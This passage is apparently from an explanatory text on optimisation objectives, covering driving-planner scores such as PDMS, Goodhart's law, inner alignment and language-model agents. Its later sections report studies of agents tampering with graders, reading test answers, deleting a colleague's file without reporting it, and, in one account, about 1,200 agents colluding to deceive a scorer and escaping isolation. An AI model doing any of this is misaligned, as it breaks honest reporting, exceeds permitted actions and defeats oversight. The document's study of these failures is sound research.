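The system needs about 0.11 seconds per decision, so the second row is closest to how it would drive in real time. In the rows with longer delays, the car also made fewer decisions, since each one had to wait for the previous command to take effect. Tolerance for delay varies between systems. The simpler networks that Weng and Yun tested finished at least 11 of 12 runs with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, but at most 1 of 12 with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

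### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and a program scores the trajectory it returns. The planner's decisions don't affect what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and produces observations from the new position, which the planner uses to plan again. Open-loop tests require much less computation, and most teams that improve a driving planner after its initial training still use them.

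Results often fail to carry over between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *LaWanle* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better results in that experiment. There are exceptions, such as *DriveHierarchy* (2026), where training a vision-language model on the open-loop skills it was worst at raised its closed-loop score from 0.9 to 8.0. The model could hardly drive at the start, so learning almost any missing skill would have helped. The harder case is a planner that already drives fairly well and that engineers then optimise against the score itself.

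### Where a driving score loses information

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied that case. They write the score of a requested trajectory u as

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u)))).

Execution (T) turns the request into motion. Measurement (m) extracts quantities such as speed and distance, h turns these into subscores, and aggregation (G) combines the subscores. A difference in behaviour that disappears at any of these stages can't affect the result.

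Their main example is PDMS, the score of a widely used benchmark called NAVSIM:

PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each subscore runs from 0 to 1. A zero in either of the first two makes the whole score zero. The benchmark also computes a subscore for driving in the right direction, but gives it no weight.

To test the effect of this omission, the researchers took trajectories that followed the route and made copies that were shifted sideways but kept the same speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both versions avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical subscores for time to collision and comfort. The shifted versions travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002. The wrong-way versions would have scored 0.28 lower if direction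 had carried a weight of 5, and 0.80 lower if it had been a gate.

These trajectories were constructed for the test, so they show what the score permits, not what planners do. The researchers also compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. With PDMS as the reward, the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner improved its PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction subscore fell from 0.980 to 0.967. NoRD, another planner trained on PDMS, started with lower scores and had more room to improve. Its PDMS rose from 0.738 to 0.846 and its direction subscore from 0.946 to 0.963.

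Pass-or-fail terms lose information when the subscores are computed. Comfort is 1 if acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and turning stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise. The braking limit is about 4 m/s², so a car that brakes for the crossing at 3.9 m/s² gets the same comfort score as one that brakes at 1 m/s², if both meet the other limits. Only 0.14% of the trajectories in the NAVSIM tests failed on comfort, so the term almost never distinguished between planners.

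As a result, rougher driving can go undetected. On another benchmark, nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the overall score of the Plan-R1 planner, but its average peak jerk along the road rose by 18% when the other traffic followed recordings and by 24% when it reacted to the car. The share of drives that passed on comfort fell by at most about one percentage point. A finer comfort term wouldn't necessarily change which planner wins. When the researchers rescored one pair of planners with three continuous versions of comfort, the newer planner kept between 65% and 98% of its lead.

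Thresholds can also exaggerate small differences. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled six plans per scene from one planner. In 1.2% of scenes, the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100.

The third loss occurs in execution. Before scoring a trajectory, NAVSIM passes it to a simulated tracking controller, a linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and control effort. The controller smooths out abrupt changes in the planned motion. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's planned trajectories rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the peak in the executed motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the variation in heading from another planner's trajectories, the average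 score changed by less than 0.01. This smoothing is useful in a car, but a score computed after the controller can't show how much of the good driving is due to the planner.

### A gain that reversed

Zhu and colleagues compared two methods of executing such a planner's output in a closed-loop simulator, on 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed in similar ones. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second. One method used the tracking controller and a simple model of the car. The other, called playback, set the car to exactly the position and speed planned for half a second later. The scenes, the scoring and each planner's first plan were the same under both. The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimisation. The optimisation was reinforcement learning in every case except TOAD, a method that searches for a better trajectory at run time.

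| Planner | Tracking: before → after | Change | Playback: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

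With tracking, reinforcement learning cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but with playback the number rose from 26 to 111. An engineer who had used only one of these methods would have been confident in the result, without knowing that the other method gave the opposite one.

The reversal depends on replanning. When the researchers kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole run and changed only how it was executed, the trained planner's score moved by only 0.005. Its successive plans suggest a cause. Suppose a car is travelling at 11 m/s and its last plan was to slow to 10 m/s half a second from now. The new plan raises the target for that same moment by 2 m/s, to 12 m/s, so the car speeds up by 1 m/s instead of slowing down by 1 m/s. If this happens at every step, each plan contains a slowdown that the car never reaches.

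In an earlier set of 287 playback runs, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans slowed down in their second half-second, but the average revision raised the speed by 2.2 m/s. All seven revisions were upward in 196 runs, compared with one run before reinforcement learning. At one junction, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With tracking, the average upward revision was only about 0.6 m/s.

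Zhu and colleagues did not isolate which part of the requested motion the tracking controller suppresses, or show that this suppression causes the reversal. They also don't claim that training taught the planners to rely on the controller. Qwen-Drive's executed motion stayed closer to its plans after training than before, which counts against a simple version of that explanation. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, and TOAD penalises discomfort and departures from its starting proposals. Either feature might have protected them, but testing this would require comparing the same planner with and without that feature. The comparison also covers only short, difficult scenes in which other traffic didn't react. Playback is less realistic than tracking in that no real car jumps to its planned position, so the losses don't predict how these planners would perform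 on a road. They do show that a gain measured with one controller may disappear with another.

Four of the same researchers investigated the cause in a later study, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a released planner to a new vehicle using 13 km of recorded city driving. Further training on a score for whole trajectories raised the planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but lowered its closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 78.1% and raised its collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%. The researchers traced this to the opening part of each plan, which is all the car carries out before replanning. A small speed error there hardly affects the score of a whole trajectory, but it recurs with each new plan and accumulates. They then scored the motion that results from repeatedly executing the opening part, and rewarded speed changes within the range of human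 drivers. The success rate rose to 95.2%. To save computation, they updated only the car's own motion during training and kept the recorded camera images.

A newer version of the NAVSIM score includes extended comfort, which checks whether the motions from two successive plans agree where they overlap in time. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally raises PDMS and lowers extended comfort. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that ReCogDrive scores 26.8 out of 100 on extended comfort, compared with 90.1 for human drivers.

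### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise, as in the optimiser's curse.
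- Extremal: optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy and the goal went together.
- Causal: an intervention changes the mechanism that connected the proxy to the goal.
- Adversarial: other people or systems, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy.

The missing weight for direction fits the extremal variant. Planners that imitate people rarely drive the wrong way, so a score that ignores direction ranks their plans almost as well as one that includes it. Optimising for that score can then produce plans where direction matters more. The comfort threshold is also extremal, in the form Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. The comfort score likewise responds to rough driving only near the threshold.

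Execution is closest to the causal variant. The tracking controller links the requested motion to the score, and replacing it changes how the two are related. The match is loose, because nobody has shown that training exploited the controller. The adversarial variant is relevant because research teams compete on these benchmarks, and some report the best of several plans, chosen with the help of the correct answers, which raises the score without improving the driving. Fu and colleagues found that choosing the best of six plans this way adds 0.9 to 1.3 points out of 100, more than the gap between the first and fifth of the earlier planners they compared.

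The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, optimising the proxy gradually stops helping. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest proxy values are associated with worse outcomes. Suppose one candidate trajectory in 1,000 leads to a collision that isn't reflected in its score, and scores highest because it never slows down. A planner that compares 10 candidates will encounter such a trajectory about 1% of the time, and one that compares 1,000 will encounter one about 63% of the time.

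Demski and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant of Goodhart's law the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian correction handles it. They consider the extremal variant harder to anticipate, because the problem doesn't show up in typical outputs. This is a reason to test a score on the outputs of an optimised planner as well as on ordinary driving.

### A test procedure

Zhu and colleagues end with advice that can be restated as four steps. The eight reward checks described earlier mostly concern the reward as written, while these steps also cover what happens between the request and the score.

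1. Probe the score before optimising it. Build pairs of trajectories that differ in one respect and match in the others, as with the wrong-way pairs. For the crossing, one pair could brake at 1 and 3.9 m/s², and another could pass a pedestrian at half a metre and at two metres. If the scores barely differ and the difference matters to people, the score needs another term or a finer scale.

2. Keep the continuous measurements. Record peak deceleration, jerk and distance to pedestrians alongside the pass-or-fail results, for both the requested and the executed motion. Report progress separately for the drives that pass the safety gates. NoRD's average progress rose by 0.09 after training, which looks like faster driving. In fact the share of trajectories passing the gates rose from 82% to 92%, progress among those that passed stayed at 0.85, and the planned speed fell slightly.

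3. Change the execution method. Run the planner from before and after optimisation with at least two controllers, in a closed loop, and compare the gains. For Qwen-Drive the gains differ by 0.525. For NoRD they differ by 0.03, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Adding delays of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, or weakening the brakes, tests the same thing under conditions a real car will meet.

4. Test again after optimising. The optimised planner produces different trajectories, so the earlier probes may have missed the differences that now matter. The stage of training matters as well. Ye and colleagues trained a planner directly on PDMS and found that it learned to make progress first, at the price of more collisions, and became safer only later. For a time its total score was below where it had started.

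If a test reveals a missing term, adding it can help. When TOAD searched for trajectories with a high PDMS, the direction subscore of the candidate with the best predicted score fell from 0.94 to 0.91 after one round of search. With a newer objective that includes direction, search slightly improved the direction subscore of the chosen trajectories, although the two versions also differed in other ways. But a new term creates a new target and doesn't change what the controller smooths away, so the engineer has to repeat all four steps with the revised score.

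## Trained policies and language-model agents

The planner at the crossing calculates the cost of continuing, slowing and stopping on every approach, so a change to the collision penalty affects its next decision. A policy trained by reinforcement learning works differently. Designers use the reward to adjust the parameters θ of a neural network, and the car then drives with the finished network:

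Training: choose θ to maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while the policy π_θ drives

On the road: action = π_θ(observations so far)

The reward is used only in training. If an engineer later changes the collision penalty from 100,000 to 10, the car drives as before. To change its behaviour, the engineer has to retrain the policy, unless the network takes the reward weights as an input, like the one Distelzweig and colleagues built. The engineer also can't vary the penalty to see when the decision changes, as they could with a planner, and has to infer the policy's objective mostly from what the car does.

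### The ideal, design and revealed specifications

Safety researchers distinguish three specifications of an agent's objective. The ideal specification is the intended objective. The design specification is the reward function the designers write. The revealed specification is the objective that best explains the agent's behaviour. Most of the faults described so far were mismatches between the ideal and design specifications, but a policy can also depart from a correct reward function.

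Suppose designers train the car in a simulator with the right costs, 100,000 for a collision and the usual costs for delay. In the simulator, people cross only where the road has white stripes. The intended policy stops when the detector fires and slows when it doesn't. Another policy does the same where there are stripes but drives on everywhere else. At the simulated crossings, both policies have an average cost of 10.2 per approach, so they earn the same reward. If the simulator also contains roads without stripes, the stripes policy scores better, because it ignores false alarms where nobody crosses.

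On a real road where the stripes have worn away, the intended policy still has an average cost of 10.2, while the stripes policy drives on every time and has an average cost of 1,000.

| Specification | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Don't hit people, wherever they cross, and don't delay passengers needlessly |
| Design | 100,000 for a collision, and 0, 4 or 10 for delay |
| Revealed | The same costs, but only where there are stripes |

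Researchers call a system outer aligned when its design specification matches the ideal one, and inner aligned when its revealed specification matches the design. The stripes policy is outer aligned but not inner aligned. The same thing happened in CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to be pursuing the wrong goal.

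More varied training can help. If 1 in 100 simulated crossings had no stripes but the usual number of pedestrians, the average penalty for the stripes policy would rise from about 10 to 20. But the policy would cause only about one extra collision in 10,000 approaches, so the learner would need a lot of practice to detect the difference. The designers would also have to think of including crossings with worn stripes.

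### Three reasons training misses its objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a gap between the objective and the trained model is unavoidable. They use the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the common belief that a model trained on an objective ends up doing the best possible job by that objective. If L(f) is the average loss of a model f over all the situations it will meet in the world, the shortfall has three parts:

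L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

- Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every policy, and may not be able to represent the best one.
- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite dataset or a simulator in place of the world.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best parameters for that data.

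Estimation error can occur at the crossing even with a perfect simulator. After a detection, slowing leads to a collision about once in 186 approaches. A learner that tries slowing 100 times has a 58% chance of seeing no collision, in which case the 100,000 penalty for a collision never enters its estimate. It then estimates a penalty of 4 for slowing and 10 for stopping, so it picks slowing, although the true expected penalty for slowing is 541. It would need about 560 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a collision.

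Maier and colleagues consider this error the most consequential because it changes what training optimises. Many models fit the same data, and training tends to find simple ones that rely on correlations that happen to hold in that data. For example, an image classifier that has seen insects mostly on leaves may fail to recognise one on an unusual background. Designers also add regularisation terms, which favour simpler or more stable solutions, so the function that training minimises usually includes more than the designers' objective.

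The premise that all three errors are always present is too strong for small problems. The crossing has two detector readings and three actions, so there are nine possible policies. A learner could try them all and find the best one exactly. The best policy is also the same for any collision penalty between about 3,900 and 147,000, so a learner could find it even with a fairly inaccurate simulator. Maier and colleagues limit their claim to realistic conditions, and the claim is hard to dispute for a network that works from camera images or text.

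They also mistakenly state that none of the three errors can be negative, when the optimisation error can be. Suppose the best model a network can represent has a loss of 5 in the world, the model that fits the training data best has a loss of 8, and a model from earlier in training has a loss of 6. If the designers stop early and keep that model, the estimation error is 3 and the optimisation error is −2. Designers often stop training early to get this lower loss. The total still can't be negative, because no model beats the best possible one, so their conclusion still holds. The correction also fits the paper's larger concern, since it means that further optimisation can make a model worse.

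The weaker part of the argument is the step from an imperfect model to a dangerous one. A car that brakes a tenth of a second late and a car that ignores unpainted crossings both miss their objective, and the decomposition doesn't distinguish between them. Maier and colleagues argue that because developers can't describe the gap mathematically, they can't tell it apart from gaps that become disastrous under strong optimisation, or know in advance the point at which optimisation becomes disastrous. They conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit.

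But a disaster that can't be ruled out may still be unlikely. The work on Goodhart's law showed that the harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how common its extreme errors are. The argument also assumes that capable agents will tend to resist correction because it would interfere with almost any goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers dispute this. Without that assumption, the argument is a good reason to test a trained policy even when its reward is correct, but it doesn't establish where optimisation should stop.

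### Recovering a world model from a policy

Brooks's reactive robots did without a central model of the world, and many trained policies likewise have no separate transition model for an engineer to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable policy must nevertheless contain the information in such a model. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

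- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities don't change.
- The agent observes the full state, and its policy takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

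An algorithm that does nothing but query the policy can then estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The algorithm estimates how often an action works by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and recording which one it chooses. For example, the agent might succeed either by having the action work at most 30 times in 100 attempts or by having it work more than 30 times. If a competent agent chooses the second, the action probably works more than 30% of the time. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

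The guarantee is weakest for rare events. The table applies the formula to the collision probabilities when a person is at the crossing, for an agent with δ = 0.1 that handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals.

| Action | True collision probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Stop | 0.001 | 0.005 |

For stopping, the error can be nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be very competent by this definition without having learned how rare a collision is after stopping. The bound on the error shrinks as goals get longer, so an agent that sometimes completes very long tasks needs an accurate model even if it often fails at them.

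Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to work, so its policy puts no useful limits on what the probabilities could be.

The theorem doesn't show which goal an agent has. The person running the algorithm supplies the goals and recovers the predictions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning recovers a goal from the predictions. An agent could predict every jump in CoinRun perfectly and still run past the coin. The theorem also doesn't cover a car trained on one fixed reward, because its policy can't take other goals as an input. A model that can be recovered from behaviour isn't necessarily stored in one part of the network, where an engineer could read or edit it.

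### One cycle of a language-model agent

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes and returns the results as more text. Suppose a user asks such an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers reuse.

1. The software assembles the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools, and everything the agent has done and received so far.
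2. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats this until the model has written a complete step, such as a command to list the files by size.
3. The software checks whether the agent has permission to run the command, and runs it.
4. The tool returns a list, in which the largest file takes up 9,100 MB. The software adds the list to the context.
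5. The model writes the next step from the longer context. It might ask who uses the file, or delete it. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time or steps.

The context plays the part of the observation history, and the network is the policy:

next step ~ π_θ(· | instructions, request, earlier steps and tool results),

where ~ means that the software draws the step at random from the probabilities. No part of this loop has to score deleting the file against asking about it. The model may write out a comparison before it acts, and that text will influence the next step, but nothing guarantees that the action follows from the comparison. Some systems generate several candidate steps and use another model to score them, which brings back an objective at run time.

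The list of files is also only an observation, showing how large a file is but not whether another team needs it. An engineer building a planner would have to add a state variable for that. A language model may take it into account without being told to, because it has learned from a great deal of text about shared files, but an engineer can't look up whether the model has done so.

### Four places where the objective enters

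For a language-model agent, the objective can enter through training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and any automatic grader.

Training has the most lasting effect, because it sets the parameters used in every later task. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that unless developers design these tasks carefully, models may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which is known as reward hacking. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the functions that evaluate it. The rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with the style of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with further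 reinforcement learning, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of training than comparing models from different companies.

The developer's instructions can forbid a shortcut, but the model has no fixed penalty for disobeying them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files belonging to the test. Strict instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the anti-cheating instructions. Cheating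 also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Cutting off internet access would have removed web searches from the available actions, but it wouldn't have stopped the probing.

A user's request usually states only one of the outcomes the user wants. Someone who asks for more space in a shared cache presumably also wants colleagues to keep the files they are using. An outcome omitted from a hand-written objective has zero weight, but a language-model agent may still give it some weight, depending on how training has shaped its response to such requests. The same request can therefore lead to different behaviour in different models.

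An automatic grader can affect an agent during training, when its scores change the agent's parameters, and at run time, but only if the agent knows or guesses how the grader will judge the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any work by teammates. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

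Rejection by an AI reviewer gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat rejected. The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A teammate's work reaches the agent as an observation and changes neither the training reward nor the instructions, yet it strongly affects which objective the agent appears to follow. In a planner that separates its belief from its objective, an observation can change the belief but not the objective.

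### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run of the build cache scenario, an agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

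| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates, and the four models with downloadable weights have rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

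A single rate also combines different faults. An agent that tampers with the scorer is pursuing a high score, while one that deletes a colleague's file may be following the user's request too literally. A developer might fix the first by protecting the grader and the second by restricting the agent's permissions.

Cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested leading models in eight settings with exploitable specifications, some involving code, and found that every model exploited some of them. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Tests also differ in how they detect cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. It uses a language model to read each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because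 this monitor can miss cases. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore more reliable than comparing rates from different tests.

A low cheating rate can still matter when many agents run at once. If agents cheat on 0.8% of tasks, a company that runs 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating daily. Agents can also act together. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

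### Optimisation problems written by language models

A language model can also write an optimisation problem and pass it to a solver, a program that finds the best solution. This makes the objective explicit and readable again, but the model may have mistranslated the request.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the translation into a description in words, a mathematical model and the solver's code. The result is right only if the model matches the description and the code matches the model. The paper lists 83 types of error, compiled with experts in the field, of which 18 concern the objective, 18 the decision variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. Errors in the objective include optimising in the wrong direction, combining terms wrongly, and writing code whose objective differs from the stated one.

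Suppose, for example, that a language model writes the objective for the crossing and subtracts the expected collision cost from the delay cost instead of adding it. On an approach where the belief is zero, the correct and wrong versions both choose to continue at a cost of 0, so a test on that approach finds no fault. After a detection, the wrong version calculates costs of −13,433 for continuing, −533 for slowing and −17 for stopping. It continues because that has the lowest cost, since the wrong sign makes an expected collision reduce the total.

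Benchmarks often check only whether the solver reaches the correct optimal value, which can also hide errors in the constraints. One error Li and colleagues describe is writing "at most two" where the problem requires "exactly two". Suppose a company has to choose exactly two of three projects with profits of 5, 3 and −1. Under either constraint, the best choice is the first two projects, for a total of 8. If the profits change to 5, −1 and −2, the correct constraint still requires two projects and gives a total of 4, while the wrong one allows the company to choose only the first and gives 5. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the answers with the correct value contained an error of this general kind.

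OptArgus checks for such errors using a coordinating agent and four specialists, one each for the objective, variables, constraints and code. Li and colleagues compared it with a single agent that checks everything in one pass, using 484 correct examples, 1,266 with planted errors and 6,292 real, expert-labelled outputs from language models. OptArgus raised fewer false alarms on the correct examples, located planted errors more accurately, was better at detecting errors in the real outputs, and wrote shorter reports. The checkers are also language models, so they could make some of the same mistakes they are looking for, but the experts' labels can be used to measure how often that happens.

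Those tests begin with a stated optimisation problem, but businesses seldom describe their needs that way. In *Opti-Agent-Bench*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built nine industrial tasks, written in the language of production managers and planners, with features that make standard solutions fail. They score the agent's understanding, mathematical model, code and final report separately, and also check whether the four are consistent. The failures they found included omitted constraints and code that didn't match the agent's own model.

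One illustration is a factory that cuts packaging film in three shifts of up to 500 metres each. Switching between grades of film takes 45 minutes and wastes about 12 metres. The quality inspectors can check only 200 metres per shift, and the rest waits for the next shift. The manager mentions the inspectors last, almost as an afterthought. Simple arithmetic shows how each kind of error would affect the plan.

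- If the agent omits the inspection limit, its plan cuts 1,500 metres a day and promises all of it to customers. The inspectors can pass only 600, so 900 metres are still waiting at the end of the first day.
- If the agent chooses the wrong problem structure and treats the task as a standard cutting problem, it ignores the order in which the factory cuts the grades. A plan that switches grades five times in an eight-hour shift then loses 60 metres of film and almost half the shift.
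- If the agent's model limits inspection to 200 metres per shift but its code only limits the day's total to 600, the code accepts a plan to cut nothing in the first shift, 100 metres in the second and 500 in the third. The inspectors can pass 300 metres that day, half of what the plan promises.

In the last case, a manager who read the mathematical model would see the inspection limit in it and approve the model. Someone would find the error only by comparing the model with the code or simulating the shifts.

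Larger problems make all of this harder. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of 223 industrial problems described in ordinary language, with 1,000 to a million variables each. Models fine-tuned for this kind of work scored 80% to 95% on textbook-style problems but only 0% to 5.5% on the industrial ones.

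## Finding which step was at fault

A wrong action doesn't show which step produced it. If a car keeps driving at the crossing after its detector fires, its belief may be too low, its predictions may understate the risk, its collision cost may be too small, or its controller may have failed to carry out a command to stop. These faults need different repairs, and repairing only one can make the car drive worse.

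### The substitution test

An engineer can look for the faulty step by replacing one step's output with the true value and recomputing the decision.

1. Log each decision: the observations, the belief, the predicted results and score of every candidate action, the chosen action and the executed one. The log has to include the rejected candidates, because the decision depends on how they compared with the winner.
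2. Compare the chosen action with the executed one. If they differ, execution is at least part of the problem.
3. Replace the belief with the true value, leave everything else as it was, and recompute the decision. Note whether the action changes.
4. Restore the original belief and do the same with the predictions, then with the objective.

The crossing car's perception software rounds any belief below 0.5 down to 0. If an engineer replaces the 0 logged after a detection with the unrounded value, 0.27, the car stops. Replacing the predictions or the collision cost changes nothing, so the engineer can check the rounding threshold first.

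The hard part is finding the true values. For the belief, the true value is the share of similar approaches on which someone steps out, not what happened on this one. If nobody stepped out this time, replacing 0.27 with 0 would make the car drive on, and a sensible stop would look like an error. Engineers can check predictions about braking on a test track. For the collision cost, somebody has to supply the intended objective, or at least say which of two outcomes is worse, though traffic law sometimes settles that.

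A replay is also valid only up to the first changed action. If the recomputed decision is to stop where the vehicle originally kept going, the later readings in the log no longer apply, and the engineer needs a simulator to go further.

A trained policy may have no separate belief or score to replace, but an engineer can edit what it observes. Adding white stripes to the camera images of an unmarked crossing would expose the policy that stops for pedestrians only where there are stripes. An engineer could test the language-model agent that deleted another team's file by adding a note to the file list saying that the team still needs it. If the agent deletes the file anyway, lack of that information wasn't the cause. Because the software draws each step at random, the engineer has to compare many runs with and without the note.

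### How much a wrong score can cost

Some errors are too small to matter, and a short calculation shows which. Let C(a) be the true expected cost of action a and Ĉ(a) the agent's estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than e. The agent picks â, the action with the lowest estimate, while the best action is a*. Then

C(â) ≤ Ĉ(â) + e ≤ Ĉ(a*) + e ≤ C(a*) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors. The middle step holds because the agent gave â the lowest estimate. The chosen action is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The loss can reach 2e. For example, if the best action costs 50 and another costs 60, errors of 5 in opposite directions give both an estimate of 55, so the agent may pick the worse one. Over k decisions, the losses can add up to 2ek.

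If each estimate is within e of the correct score and the lowest estimate is more than 2e below the next, the agent has certainly picked the best action. After a detection, the correct scores at the crossing are 37 for stopping and 541 for slowing. The margin is 504, so errors of less than 252 in each score can't change the decision. After a silent reading, the correct scores are 8.3 for slowing and 10.2 for stopping, so errors of 1 in opposite directions can change the decision.

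The bound can be far too pessimistic when the errors all point the same way. A planner that leaves the same cost of 50 out of every score has an e of 50 and loses nothing. What matters is how much the errors differ between actions:

loss = (error for the chosen action − error for the best action) − margin in the estimates,

where each error is the true cost minus the estimate, and the margin is how far the best action's estimate lies above the chosen one's.

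### Errors that cancel

Suppose an engineer has entered a collision cost of 1,000 instead of 100,000, and someone else has set the prior too high, at 1 in 19 instead of 1 in 50, so the belief after a detection is 0.5 instead of 0.27. The car calculates costs of 250 for continuing, 14 for slowing and 10.5 for stopping, so it correctly stops.

Now the engineer corrects only the belief. Slowing scores 9.4 and stopping 10.3, so the car slows, and the true expected cost of its decision rises from 37 to 541. The car stops rather than slows when the belief multiplied by the collision cost exceeds about 316. With both errors present, that product was 500, so the car stopped. It is 269 with only the belief corrected and about 27,000 with both errors corrected.

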